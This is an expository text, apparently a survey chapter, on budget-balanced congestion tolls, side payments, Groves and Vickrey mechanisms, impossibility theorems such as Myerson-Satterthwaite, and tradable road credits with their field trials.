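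Better tolls could not lower the ratio of 2 without a breakthrough in computing. Paccagnan and Gairing (2021), in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, consider a planner who can simply assign every agent to a set of roads. They prove that even then, finding an allocation guaranteed to cost less than a certain multiple of the optimum is NP-hard. If every road has the cost function ℓ, that multiple is the largest value, over whole numbers x, of

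E[P · ℓ(P)] / (x · ℓ(x)),

where P is a random number of users with a Poisson distribution and a mean of x. The fraction compares a road's expected total cost when its traffic is random with its total cost when exactly x agents use it. For ℓ(x) = x it equals 1 + 1/x, which is highest at x = 1, where it is 2. For costs with powers up to 2 and 3, the limits are 5 and 15.

Paccagnan and Gairing then construct taxes that can be computed in polynomial time and bring the price of anarchy to this limit. In the worst case, a planner with limited computing power can therefore do as well by setting taxes as by assigning routes directly. The limit is much lower when congestion is only a small part of travel time. If the travel time on each road with x users is ax + b, and a is at most a tenth of a lone user's travel time, the limit falls from 2 to 1.1.

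Worst-case ratios may be a poor guide to typical games. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove that when a game reaches the worst ratio for its class, every agent is indifferent between their equilibrium choice and their choice at the optimum. They conclude that such equilibria are probably rare and easy to escape. The two drivers who swapped roads are indifferent in this way. But equilibria that are almost as bad can be much more stable. If the detour cost 1.5 instead of 2, each driver would lose 0.5 by going back, and the total cost would still be 2.5 times the optimum.

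None of these guarantees includes a balanced budget. Paccagnan and Gairing's taxes are never negative, so the planner collects a surplus whenever anyone pays, and their measure of social cost excludes the taxes. The tolls in *Cost-Balancing Tolls for Atomic Network Congestion Games* (Fotakis and Spirakis, 2010) balance the costs of different paths, not the planner's budget. They can make any given allocation an equilibrium when all agents share an origin and destination.

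The fixed tolls are the easiest to balance. If each agent's toll is split equally among the other agents, no agent can affect its own refund, so the equilibria stay the same. The ratios of 2 and 2.155 therefore still hold, and the budget balances in every state. Tolls that vary with traffic need a more carefully designed refund, because an agent's switch can change what the others pay.

### Why free bargaining can fail

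If the agents pay each other, the budget balances automatically because every payment goes to another member of the group. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, study players who can make binding offers, before a game starts, of payments that depend on what everyone does. They find that the outcome can still be inefficient, even if all players know each other's payoffs and contracts cost nothing.

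A prisoner's dilemma shows how this can happen. The payoffs below come from *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026). Higher numbers are better, and Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| Row defects | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Without payments, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0.2. Suppose each offers the other 0.4 for cooperating. This seems to solve the problem, because a player who defects gains 0.4 in the game but loses the 0.4 payment.

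In Jackson and Wilkie's setting, however, Row can do better by replacing that offer with two others. Row promises Column slightly more than 0.2 if Row defects and Column cooperates, and promises Column 1 if Row cooperates. The second promise in effect fines Row for cooperating, so Column can be sure that Row will defect. Column's best response is then to cooperate, and Row ends up with almost 0.8 instead of 0.6.

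Either player can secure almost 0.8 in this way, whatever the other has offered. But mutual cooperation produces only 1.2 in total, so at least one player would get 0.6 or less and prefer to change their offer. Mutual cooperation therefore cannot be an equilibrium. Although the players can use payments to reward cooperation, each player can gain more here by using them to exploit the other.

*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players can achieve more efficiency of a certain type when they take turns making offers than when they make them simultaneously.

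### Payments that depend on compliance

Liu and colleagues restrict the offers to promises to pay another player only if that player follows a prescribed strategy. The payer can put the money in escrow and get it back if the recipient deviates. Row can no longer impose a fine on itself, because payments do not depend on what the payer does.

A plan of this kind must meet two conditions. First, the payments a player receives must be at least as large as the player's gain from breaking the plan. Second, nobody may promise any group of players more than the loss that group could cause by deviating. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player promises the other 0.4 for cooperating. A player who defects alone gains 0.4 in the game but forfeits the promised 0.4, so the first condition just holds. The second also holds, because each player would lose 0.6 if the other defected. The payments cancel out,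 and both players end up with 0.6 instead of 0.2.

The conditions do not guarantee efficiency, because any ordinary equilibrium also meets them with zero payments. But Liu and colleagues prove that some payment plan supports the social optimum whenever payoffs are sums of interactions between pairs of players. Congestion games have this form when delay rises linearly with the number of users, because each user of a road adds a fixed delay for every other user.

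On Pigou's roads with four drivers, each driver on the narrow road can promise 1/8 to each driver on the wide road. Each driver on the wide road then receives 1/4 for staying there, the amount that driver would gain by switching. Each driver on the narrow road pays 1/4, so these payments reproduce the planner's toll and subsidy.

Computing the social optimum is NP-hard in general for games made up of pairwise interactions. Liu and colleagues therefore give a method that finds a plan where no small change in strategies would noticeably raise total welfare. They also give a learning rule in which players adjust their strategies and payments from experience. In their simulations of random games, the same learning rules achieved higher welfare with payments than without.

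### Which equilibrium the payments guarantee

Liu and colleagues model a two-stage game in which players first promise payments and then choose actions. Without a mediator, their general theorem guarantees only a Nash equilibrium of the game's "agent normal form", which treats each of a player's decisions as made by a separate agent with that player's payoff. At such an equilibrium, a player cannot gain by changing only their payments or only their action, but might gain by changing both.

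In the prisoner's dilemma above, changing both does not help Row. If Row withdraws its payment, Column can respond by defecting. Row then gets 0.2 by defecting too, or 0.4 by cooperating and collecting Column's payment. Either amount is less than 0.6.

Liu and colleagues change some of the payoffs to show how the plan can fail. Mutual defection now gives each player 0.5, and if only Column defects, Row gets 0.4 and Column 0.55. The other payoffs stay the same. Column must pay Row at least 0.4 to stop Row from defecting. Row will pay at most 0.2, because Row could withdraw its payment, keep cooperating and still get at least 0.4 plus Column's payment. Column therefore gets at most 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4 from mutual cooperation. Column can get at least 0.5 by withdrawing its payment and defecting, so no payment plan can make mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium of the full two-stage game.

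The proof of the guarantee also relies on players punishing anyone who stops paying them. They respond with whatever actions hurt that person most, even if those actions also hurt themselves. This is less plausible in larger groups. With ten drivers, each of the five on the narrow road would pay 0.08 to each of the five on the wide road, or 0.4 in total. If one driver on the narrow road stopped paying, the punishment would require all five on the wide road to switch to the narrow one, raising its cost from 0.5 to 1.

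But only one driver has a reason to switch. After losing one payment, each driver on the wide road bears 0.68, and the first to switch would bear 0.6. A second would bear 0.7, so the rest would stay. The driver who stopped paying therefore saves 0.4 and loses only 0.1. With four drivers, the saving and the loss are both 1/4. Free-riding is more tempting in a larger group because each driver's payment has less effect on what the others do.

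Liu and colleagues get a stronger result with a binding mediator. The mediator offers each player a package of a prescribed strategy and a net payment, and a player who accepts must carry out both. Every finite game has a balanced set of packages that supports the social optimum as a Nash equilibrium of the full game, in which players accept or decline. This includes the modified prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation needs no net payments once both players have committed to it.

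The mediator can enforce the packages but cannot make anyone accept them. Each player must do at least as well by accepting as they would if they refused and the others then kept that player's payoff as low as possible. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this threat need not be credible. With four drivers, a driver who refuses would bear a cost of 1 if the other three all took the narrow road. But if the others carried on as planned, a driver assigned to the narrow road could refuse the package, take that road anyway and bear a cost of only 1/2, compared with 3/4 under the agreement.

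## What private information rules out, and what can still be achieved

In the last section, drivers paid each other, and everyone knew how the others valued each road. If only the drivers know their own values, the planner has to ask for them, and the payments must give drivers a reason to answer truthfully. In the 1970s and early 1980s, economists proved that such payments often cannot balance the budget.

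The same conflict arises without congestion. Suppose a city has one parking slot outside a station, and several drivers want it. Each driver privately knows how much money the slot is worth to them. The efficient choice is to give it to the driver who values it most. As with tolls, money that leaves the group counts as a loss.

### Groves payments

If the planner simply asks for values and charges nothing, every driver will exaggerate. Theodore Groves published a general remedy in 1973. The planner chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value, and pays each driver i

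(the total reported value of that outcome to everyone else) + hᵢ,

where hᵢ can depend on the other drivers' reports but not on driver i's own.

Driver i also gets their own value from the outcome, so their payoff is the group's total value plus hᵢ. The planner chooses the outcome that maximizes this total, calculated with the value driver i reports. A false report therefore cannot lead to a better outcome for driver i. This makes telling the truth a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others report.

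Suppose three drivers value the slot at 10, 6 and 2, and the planner sets each hᵢ to minus the highest value among the other drivers. The driver with value 10 wins. The others get nothing from this outcome, so the winner's payment is just hᵢ, a charge of 6. Each loser receives 10, the winner's value, and pays back 10 through hᵢ, for a total of zero. This is the second-price auction that William Vickrey proposed in 1961. Like a marginal-cost toll, the charge equals the loss the winner imposes on others, because the slot would otherwise go to the driver who values it at 6.

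The winner would pay 6 if they reported any value above 6, and would lose the slot if they reported less. The second driver could win only by reporting more than 10, and would then pay 10 for a slot they value at 6.

### Why the payments cannot always balance

With two drivers who value the slot at a and b, the loser receives the winner's value, which is the larger of the two. The planner's total payout is therefore max(a, b) + h₁(b) + h₂(a). For this to be zero in every case, there must be two functions f and g such that

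max(a, b) = f(a) + g(b).

No such functions exist, and the values 0 and 1 are enough to show it. The right-hand side sums to f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1) over the cases (0, 0) and (1, 1), and to the same total over (0, 1) and (1, 0). But the larger value in each case sums to 0 + 1 = 1 over the first pair of cases and 1 + 1 = 2 over the second.

A different kind of payment would not help. If the second driver reports b, the first driver wins with any report above b. If the payment varied among those reports, a winner would choose the report with the lowest payment. The same is true of losing reports, so there can be only one price for winning and one for losing. The price for winning must be exactly b higher, which makes these Groves payments. If it were b + 0.1 higher, a driver with a value of b + 0.05 would rather lose, although the slot should go to them.

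That argument requires values that can fall anywhere in a range. If 0 and 1 were the only possible values, the planner could give the slot to a driver who reports 1, toss a coin to break a tie, and charge nothing. A driver with value 0 would gain nothing by lying.

The proof extends to any number of drivers. With n drivers, balance would require n − 1 times the highest value to equal a sum of functions that each leave out one driver's value. To test this, we evaluate both sides at every combination in which each driver's value is 0 or 1, adding the result if the number of 1s is even and subtracting it if the number is odd. Each function that leaves out a driver's value then sums to zero. The highest value sums to −1, because it is 1 in every combination except the one with all zeros.

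Green and Laffont's general theorem covers any group choosing among outcomes, not just the allocation of a slot. It assumes that each person's payoff is the value they place on the outcome plus the net amount of money they receive, and that people could value the outcomes in any way. As Csóka (2026) restates the theorem in *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism*, only Groves payments combine efficient choices with truth-telling as a dominant strategy, and in general they cannot balance exactly.

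Balance is sometimes possible if the planner knows more about the form of people's preferences. *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Laffont and Maskin, 1980) studies choices that vary smoothly, such as how many buses to run. It finds that, with two people, payments that vary smoothly with the reports can never balance if each person can always shift the outcome slightly by changing their report and their preferences meet a technical condition on curvature.

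There is an exception with three or more people. Suppose each resident values K buses an hour at θK − K²/2 and privately knows their own θ. The best K is the average of the θs, and the Groves payments, before adding the hᵢ, total a multiple of the square of the θs' sum. Each term in the expanded square involves the θs of only one or two residents. With three residents, every term therefore omits someone's θ, and the planner can subtract the term through that person's hᵢ. With two residents, the product of their θs involves both of them, so the planner cannot subtract it through either hᵢ. The refunds for four drivers on Pigou's roads worked similarly, since the two drivers outside each pair received what the pair paid. Laffont and Maskin credit the exception to Groves and Martin Loeb, and conjecture that it is the only nontrivial one.

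### How much the planner can return

The planner can still return part of the money, as long as no driver's refund depends on their own report. Naroditskiy and Steinberg use a rule that Martin Bailey proposed in 1997 and Ruggiero Cavallo generalized in 2006. With n drivers, each receives 1/n of the revenue the planner would have raised without that driver.

| Driver's value | Auction payment | Revenue without this driver | Refund | Net payment |
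|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.67 | 5.33 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | −2 |

The refunds add up to 3⅓, so the planner keeps 2⅔ of the 6 collected.

With m identical slots, this rule always returns at least (n − m − 1)/n of the revenue, which is 80 percent for one slot and ten drivers. A more complicated rule, which Hervé Moulin found in 2009 and Mingyu Guo and Vincent Conitzer found independently, raises that guarantee to about 98 percent, the most that any such rule can guarantee. But with nine slots for ten drivers, both guarantees fall to zero. *Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2014) studies similar refunds when the objects differ, and notes that, by Green and Laffont's theorem, no rule can always refund all the revenue in this setting either.

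A planner who is willing to give up some efficiency can balance the budget exactly, for example by excluding a driver at random, holding the auction between the other two, and giving the proceeds to the excluded driver. Excluded drivers can't affect the amount they receive, so truth-telling is still a dominant strategy. With values of 10, 6 and 2, the slot goes to the driver with value 10 two thirds of the time and otherwise to the driver with value 6, so the group gains 8⅔ on average, compared with 10 − 2⅔ = 7⅓ under the efficient auction with refunds. With values of 10, 0 and 0, however, the efficient auction collects nothing and the group gains 10, while excluding a driver at random lowers the average to 6⅔.

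### Why congestion makes refunds easier

In the parking example, the price depends on a single rival's value and can fall to zero if that rival leaves. On a congested road, each user pays at least for the delay they cause others, and when traffic is heavy, one driver leaving hardly changes that delay.

Naroditskiy and Steinberg study a single road where each driver privately knows what a trip is worth to them. They assume that delay is a convex function of traffic and grows more slowly than exponentially. Under these assumptions, the share of revenue returned by the Bailey–Cavallo refunds approaches 100 percent as the number of drivers increases, whatever fraction of the drivers should use the road.

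They also calculate guarantees for finite numbers. If delay rises in a straight line with traffic and the efficient number of users is x, the refunds return at least

(x − 1)(x − 2) / (x(x + 1))

of the revenue. This is 65 percent for 10 users and 96 percent for 100. If only a few of the n drivers should use the road, the bound (n − x − 1)/n is better. Taking the better bound in each case, the planner can always return about 60 percent with 20 drivers, or about 40 percent if delay rises with the square of traffic.

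The payments also approach marginal-cost tolls as the number of users grows. Suppose each extra driver adds c to everyone's delay. With m users, the auction payment is between (m − 1)c and (m + 1)c, and the marginal-cost toll is mc, so for 100 users the two differ by at most 1 percent. With a continuum of users, the two are equal, and the Bailey–Cavallo refund becomes the equal refund of earlier sections.

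On networks with several roads, the result needs further assumptions, mainly that removing one driver does not noticeably change efficient traffic on a busy road. The refunds can also cause a deficit, because revenue sometimes rises when a driver leaves. In one of Naroditskiy and Steinberg's examples, six agents pay a total of 8, but five of them would pay 12 without the sixth. Cavallo's version avoids deficits by basing each refund on the lowest revenue that could result from any report the recipient might make. Naroditskiy and Steinberg leave open how large a deficit the simpler rule can cause.

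### Truth-telling that is best on average

Exact balance becomes possible if truth-telling only has to be best on average, given what each driver believes about the others. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet take this approach in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), and *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that Kenneth Arrow arrived at the same payments independently. Each person receives a payment equal to the average effect their report has on the others, and the others pay for it in equal shares.

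Suppose two drivers want the slot, and each knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the first driver reports a, the second gets the slot whenever their own value b is above a. The average value that the second driver gets from the slot is therefore (1 − a²)/2, and the second driver pays the first this amount. In return, the first pays the second (1 − b²)/2. If a is larger than b, the first driver wins and makes a net payment of

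(a² − b²)/2.

If the two drivers' values are 0.8 and 0.4, the winner pays the loser 0.24. Every payment goes from one driver to the other, so the budget balances exactly.

To check that truth-telling is best on average, suppose a driver with value v reports r while the other driver is truthful. The driver wins with probability r, and the average of b² is 1/3, so the expected payoff is

vr − r²/2 + 1/6.

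This is highest at r = v. But a driver with value 0.8 who knew the other's value was 0.4 would report just over 0.4 and pay almost nothing. The scheme therefore depends on what drivers know about each other, and the planner must know how likely different values are.

Before learning their own value, a truthful driver can still expect an average payoff of 1/3, even if the other driver lies. Csóka explains that this kind of guarantee holds with two people but can fail with three. In Csóka's example, each of three residents is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 6 from a project. The project should go ahead if at least two residents would gain. Under expected-externality payments, a lone supporter receives 1 from each opponent, and a lone opponent pays 1 to each supporter.

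Suppose one resident would lose from the project, a second would gain, and both claim they would gain. Their combined payoff rises from 1 to 6 if the third resident is an opponent, and from 3 to 4 if the third is a supporter. The pair therefore profits by lying together, at the third resident's expense. Csóka describes another balanced scheme, in which the planner considers the reports one at a time. If a report raises someone else's expected payoff, that person pays the reporter the gain, and if it lowers their expected payoff, the reporter compensates them for the loss. No group can then raise its expected total payoff by lying, as long as everyone outside the group is truthful.

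### Turning average balance into exact balance

Recent work shows that balance on average and exact balance are much closer than they look. Bei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets*, give a method for converting one into the other. Applied to the parking slot, it starts from the second-price auction and arrives at the expected-externality payments:

1. In the auction, a driver with value a pays a²/2 on average. The planner charges this amount instead of the actual price, whether or not the driver wins.
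2. These charges average 1/6 per driver. The planner refunds 1/6 to each, so the budget now balances on average.
3. The planner passes each driver's net charge to the other driver. The first driver ends up paying (a² − b²)/2, and the budget balances exactly.

None of these steps changes a driver's incentive to report truthfully. The first leaves the driver's average payment for any given report unchanged, the second adds a constant, and the third adds an amount that averages zero and that the driver cannot influence.

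The method requires each driver's value to be independent of the others'. If the values were correlated, a driver's own value would help predict the amount the other driver passes on, and that amount would no longer average zero. Payments must also be able to go either way. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) removes this second requirement for markets with buyers and sellers by routing the money through a common pool.

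Under these conditions, a planner who can balance the budget on average can also balance it in every case, so nobody outside the group has to cover deficits. The drivers bear the risk instead. This is harmless in the model, where they care only about averages, but Cavallo's point that real people dislike losses still applies. The conversion also weakens the incentive to tell the truth, because doing so is now best only on average, whereas in the auction it was best whatever the others reported.

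Odahara (2026), in *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, relies on drivers' pessimism to keep the auction's incentives. The planner announces two payment rules before the drivers report, then chooses between them afterwards by a procedure that ignores the reports. Under the first rule, driver 1 pays the usual auction price, if any, and drivers 2 and 3 share the auction's revenue. Under the second, drivers 2 and 3 pay the usual price, if any, and driver 1 receives all the revenue. Both rules balance the budget exactly.

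If each driver assumes the worst, driver 1 expects the first rule and the others expect the second. They then compare their possible reports exactly as they would in an ordinary auction. Odahara proves that the method fails if the drivers know the odds of each rule, unless the original payments already balanced. People who take part repeatedly might learn the odds, so the method mainly suits one-off or irregular events.

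### When one driver already owns the slot

So far the drivers have had to take part. Suppose instead that one of the two owns the slot and can keep it. An owner with value v expects v²/2 + 1/6 from the balanced scheme above, while keeping the slot is worth v. Every owner who values the slot at more than about 0.18 therefore refuses to take part. At v = 1, for example, the owner expects 2/3 from the scheme and gets 1 by keeping the slot.

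The other driver could pay the owner to join. Even a driver with value 0 expects 1/6 from the scheme, so the planner could transfer 1/6 from the other driver to the owner and the other driver would still be willing to take part. An owner with value 1 would then expect 5/6, which is still too little for the owner to join.

No other balanced scheme can do better if it always gives the slot to the driver who values it more. In any such scheme, a driver with value v wins with probability v. For truth-telling to be best on average, the driver's expected payoff must rise with v at a rate equal to that probability, so it must be v²/2 plus a constant. An owner with value 1 accepts only if the constant is at least 1/2, and the other driver needs a constant of at least 0. Since v²/2 averages 1/6, the two drivers' combined payoff must average at least 1/6 + 1/2 + 1/6 = 5/6. The slot is worth only 2/3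 on average to whoever values it more, which leaves a shortfall of 1/6.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the general theorem in 1983. It covers one buyer and one seller whose private values are independent and could lie anywhere in two overlapping ranges. No scheme can meet four conditions at once: each side does best on average by telling the truth, both sides join voluntarily, the budget balances, and trade happens exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. By the conversion above, the theorem would still hold if the budget only had to balance on average.

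The theorem still allows some trade. In the parking example, a fixed price of 1/2 balances the budget and captures 75 percent of the possible gain. The best balanced scheme transfers the slot only if the other driver values it at least 1/4 more than the owner does, which captures about 84 percent. Bei and colleagues prove that the best balanced scheme always captures at least half of the possible gain, even in markets with many buyers and sellers who each trade one item. Liu, Qin, Ren and Wang had found cases with one buyer and one seller in which the best balanced scheme's share is arbitrarily close to half, so no higher guarantee is possible.

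Bei and colleagues show that if the planner can use outside money to run an average deficit of 1 percent of the possible gain, the worst-case guarantee rises from 50 percent to at least 56.6 percent. With a deficit of 10 percent, it rises to about 73.5 percent. Full efficiency is guaranteed only if the subsidy can be as large as the whole gain. The parking example already needs a subsidy that large. The slot is worth 1/2 on average to the owner and 2/3 on average to whoever values it more, so the gain and the required subsidy are both 1/6.

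The problem also depends on who has a claim to the slot. Suppose nobody owns it, and the city will toss a coin if either driver refuses the scheme. Refusing is then worth v/2, which is less than v²/2 + 1/6 for every v, so both drivers join. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer studied the general case in 1987 and found that efficient trade is possible when ownership is divided evenly enough.

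Birulin (2006), in *Public goods with congestion*, finds that when a public good can fill up, efficient provision, a balanced budget and voluntary participation are compatible in a wide class of economies. An earlier theorem shows that these three goals conflict for public goods that never fill up.

### When the planner cannot see who did what

Another limit applies even if everyone's values and costs are known. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström considers partners whose individual efforts nobody else can observe. Suppose two partners maintain a private road and share its income. An effort of e adds e to the income and costs the partner e²/2. Their joint gain is largest when each makes an effort of 1, which produces an income of 2 at a total cost of 1. With equal shares, each partner keeps only half of the income from any extra effort, so each chooses an effort of 1/2. Their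 joint gain is then 0.75 instead of 1.

No other way of sharing the income solves this. If one partner cuts their effort from 1 to 1/2, income falls by 0.5 and that partner's effort costs fall by 0.375. To deter this, the partner's share must fall by at least 0.375. Nobody can tell which partner slacked, so the other partner's share must also fall by at least 0.375. Together the shares would have to fall by at least 0.75, but if they always add up to the income, they fall by only 0.5. Holmström proves that efficient effort cannot be an equilibrium under any balanced sharing rule, as long as output and costs vary smoothly with effort.

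An outsider can solve the problem by agreeing to pay each partner 1 if income reaches 2, and to keep all the income otherwise. Efficient effort is then an equilibrium in which the outsider breaks even. In the terms used for tolls, the scheme balances at the target but not in every state. It also has a bad equilibrium in which neither partner makes any effort, because one partner alone would need an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn 1.

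Holmström's argument works because either partner could be responsible for a shortfall. Suppose the planner on Pigou's roads has assigned two of four drivers to each road, and can count the cars but not identify them. If a third car appears on the narrow road and only one driver has switched, it must belong to one of the two drivers assigned to the wide road. The planner can fine each of them 0.3 and give the money to the other two. A driver who switches saves 0.25 in travel time but pays 0.3, so the assignment is an equilibrium and the budget balances.

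### Why balanced tolls escape these theorems

Arieli's toll and subsidy balance at the optimum, and tolls with a floating refund are budget-balanced in every state. Neither scheme contradicts the theorems, because both rely on assumptions that the theorems do not make.

If the planner knows how delay depends on traffic and how drivers trade time for money, it does not need to ask them. If it has to ask a small group, and truth-telling must be best whatever the others report, Green and Laffont's theorem implies that no scheme can guarantee both efficiency and a balanced budget. If truth-telling only has to be best on average, expected-externality payments can still balance the budget when drivers' private values are independent. The conflict also disappears with a continuum of agents, as in Lahkar and Mukherjee's public-good scheme.

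Arieli's scheme relies on equilibrium instead of dominant strategies. The better road for each driver depends on where the others go, and drivers only need a reason to stay on their road once traffic has reached the target. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation*, observe that this is a much weaker requirement than dominant strategies. They cite a 1977 result by Groves and John Ledyard, who designed games whose equilibria are all efficient for economies with public goods. Sandholm's price schemes attach payments to routes and require no information from drivers.

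Green and Laffont's theorem applies again if the planner insists on dominant strategies and drivers' values are private. Insisting on dominant strategies would not be a problem if the planner knew everyone's costs, because the planner could then assign each driver to a road, heavily fine anyone who left it, and share the fines among the others.

**Observed choices.** A planner who sees which road each driver takes can base tolls on that choice. Holmström's theorem applies when the planner sees only everyone's combined result and cannot rule anyone out as the cause of a shortfall. Jalota and Tsao's minibus drivers, who could lie about their route, are an intermediate case.

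Participation is compulsory, so drivers cannot reject the tolls and keep the free road they had before. If they could, and their values were private, they would be in the same position as the owner of the parking slot, and the conflict that Myerson and Satterthwaite found could return. Voluntary participation is much less of a problem when the planner knows everyone's costs and can tailor refunds to each group, as Guo and Yang propose. Getting such refunds right would be hard, as the Seattle data show.

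## Balancing with tokens and tradable credits instead of money

In most of the schemes described so far, the planner collects tolls and pays out subsidies or refunds, and the payments may exceed the tolls. A planner can avoid this by issuing a currency that can be spent only on road use. In some schemes, drivers can sell this currency to each other for money, and researchers usually call its units credits or permits. In others, such as the token schemes described later, drivers must earn and spend it themselves.

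Economists first proposed tradable permits in the 1960s to limit pollution. Brands, Verhoef and colleagues (2019) note in *Tradable permits to manage urban mobility* that the idea of using them for road traffic dates to at least 1997, but that the costs of trading and of monitoring drivers long made it look impractical. Smartphones and automatic vehicle detection have since lowered both costs.

### Credits on Pigou's roads

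Suppose the planner gives every driver half a credit for each day's trip. Taking the narrow road requires one credit, taking the wide road requires none, and unused credits expire at the end of the day. There are enough credits for half the drivers to take the narrow road. If credits cost nothing, everyone would want one, so the price rises until only half the drivers do. When the drivers split evenly, the narrow road saves each of its users 1/2 over the wide road, so a credit costs 1/2.

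Each driver on the narrow road buys half a credit for 1/4, and each driver on the wide road sells half a credit for 1/4. These payments equal Arieli's toll and subsidy, but the planner sets no price and handles no money. Every purchase is another driver's sale, so the payments balance in every state.

In general, let route i charge kᵢ credits, and give each driver k̄ credits, the average charge at the target. If the market price is p, a driver on route i makes a net payment of

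p(kᵢ − k̄).

If the credit charges are proportional to the marginal-cost tolls, each traveler's net payment equals the toll minus a refund that is the same for everyone. Doubling all the charges and endowments would halve the credit price and change nothing else. Yang and Wang developed the theory for road networks in 2011. *Pcoins for parking* (Brands, Verhoef and Knockaert, 2021) summarizes it as showing that the right charge on each road and the right distribution of credits together produce the best traffic pattern.

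Credits and tolls respond differently to unexpected changes because the number of credits is fixed. When 20 percent more drivers than expected used Pigou's roads, Arieli's fixed payments left a deficit of 0.05. If the planner issues the same total number of credits, the right number of drivers still take the narrow road and the payments still balance. But in the earlier example, where repairs cut the wide road's time to 0.6, the credits still let half the drivers take the narrow road, when only 30 percent should. The price falls to 0.1 and the average travel time is 0.55. A fixed toll gave the same average, but it left too few drivers on the narrow road.

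Whether a charge or tradable permits work better under uncertainty depends on what the planner is unsure about. In numerical examples with infection risk, Geng (2025, *Tradable permits and travel behavior*) finds that a charge outperforms permits when travelers' private cost of infection is uncertain. Permits perform better when people can save them for later. Brands and colleagues cite other research in which credits do better under uncertainty if congestion costs rise steeply.

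The market may also leave the price undetermined. In the earlier example of hurried and patient drivers on Pigou's roads, the hurried half buy credits and the patient half sell them at any price between 0.5 and 1.5. Traffic is the same throughout this range, but a higher price moves more money to the patient drivers. *Managing network congestion with a tradable credit scheme* (2020) proves that the price is unique if the total demand for credits always falls as the price rises, a condition this example does not meet.

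### Distributing and trading the credits

When trading costs nothing, the initial distribution of credits, like a refund, determines who gains but does not change the traffic. In Milchtaich's example of two bridges, an equal refund harmed the larger group. If crossing the left bridge costs one credit, the planner can give 0.85 of a credit to each member of the larger group and 0.2 to each member of the smaller one. A credit trades at a price equivalent to 3 minutes, so these endowments are worth 2.55 and 0.6 minutes, the same as the refunds that left both groups better off.

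Finding such endowments is as hard as finding the right refunds. In *Personalized Pareto-improving Congestion Pricing and Tradable Credit Schemes*, Chen, Seshadri and colleagues simulate 7,500 commuters who choose whether to drive or take transit and when to leave. Equal credits perform the same as tolls with equal refunds, and some commuters lose under both. Nobody loses when the planner tailors the credits to each person, but in the simulation the planner can calculate exactly how much each person would otherwise lose.

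Trading takes effort, which uses up part of the gain. If selling a credit on Pigou's roads costs the seller 0.1 in effort, the price rises to 0.55 and every driver's total cost rises from 0.75 to 0.775. Traffic stays the same in this example, but in other cases trading costs can move it away from the target, especially if buyers and sellers have to find each other and negotiate.

Brands and colleagues therefore designed a market in which everyone trades with a bank through a phone app. The bank has a target for the number of permits people use each week. After each trade, it compares the permits people still hold with the number left under the target. If they hold too many, the bank raises the price a step to encourage selling, and if they hold too few, it lowers the price a step. To discourage speculation, the market limits people to trading one permit at a time, charges them a small fee,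 and bars them from holding more permits than they could still use that week.

The drawback is that the budget no longer balances exactly. People tend to buy from the bank when the price is low and sell to it when the price is high, so Brands and colleagues expect the bank to run a deficit.

### Trials with permits

Several field trials have since tested the bank. *The impact of tradable rush hour permits on peak demand* (Geng, Brands and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2019 trial with 91 students at a Beijing university. For two weeks, the students could pick up a free breakfast on weekdays. Half of them needed a permit to do so between 7:20 and 8:00 a.m. in the first week, and the other half needed one in the second. All the students could keep any money left in their trading accounts.

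In the weeks without permits, 73 percent of pickups were in the rush hour. With permits, the share was 55 percent in one group and 52 percent in the other. The permit price did not settle. It fell from 3 yuan to 2.1 in the first week and rose to 3.1 in the second. Students who started with more permits and less money came during the rush hour more often, although the total value was the same. In standard theory the mix should not matter, because students could trade permits for money immediately. A planner who hands out permits may therefore see a smaller response than theory predicts.

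A trial at a Dutch motoring association had weaker results. From November 2019 to January 2020, 65 employees alternated between two weeks in which they had to use a permit to park at the office and two weeks in which they did not. The organizers aimed to cut parking by about 20 percent, but participants parked an average of 2.01 times a week in the permit weeks and 1.98 times in the others.

Brands and colleagues report that active traders parked about 15 percent less, but this is only suggestive, because they may have been more willing to change their habits anyway. Many others did nothing, and the app bought permits for them automatically, which pushed the price up throughout the trial. They could not lose money because the organizers had given everyone a large enough starting budget. Two participants also manipulated the price before the organizers fixed a gap in the software.

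The largest of these trials, reported in Geng, Wang and colleagues' *Tradable Permits versus Congestion Charge on Managing Morning Peak Travel Behavior*, compared permits with a congestion charge. In 2021 the researchers recruited 532 Beijing car drivers and recorded their trips with in-car devices. Leaving between 7 and 8 a.m. required two permits, and leaving in the half hour before or after required one. Permits started at 10 yuan, and the charge was 10 or 20 yuan for the same periods. Geng's later analysis of 358 drivers finds that permits reduced the average participant's daily points, the trial's measure of rush-hour driving, by about 28 percent, while the charge reduced them by about 26 percent.

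The two policies therefore had similar effects on driving, but participants preferred the permits. The share who found permits acceptable rose from 26 percent before the trial to 45 percent after it, while the share who found the charge acceptable rose from 15 to 31 percent. Asked which was fairer, 79 percent chose permits. The organizers gave drivers in both groups money to cover their costs, so the preference was not simply a reaction to paying out of pocket.

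These trials show that people change their plans when a permit has a price. They involved too few people to reduce congestion noticeably, so participants never experienced the faster trips that are supposed to make the scheme worthwhile. The organizers also paid for the incentives, but in a real scheme the money would have to come from other travelers.

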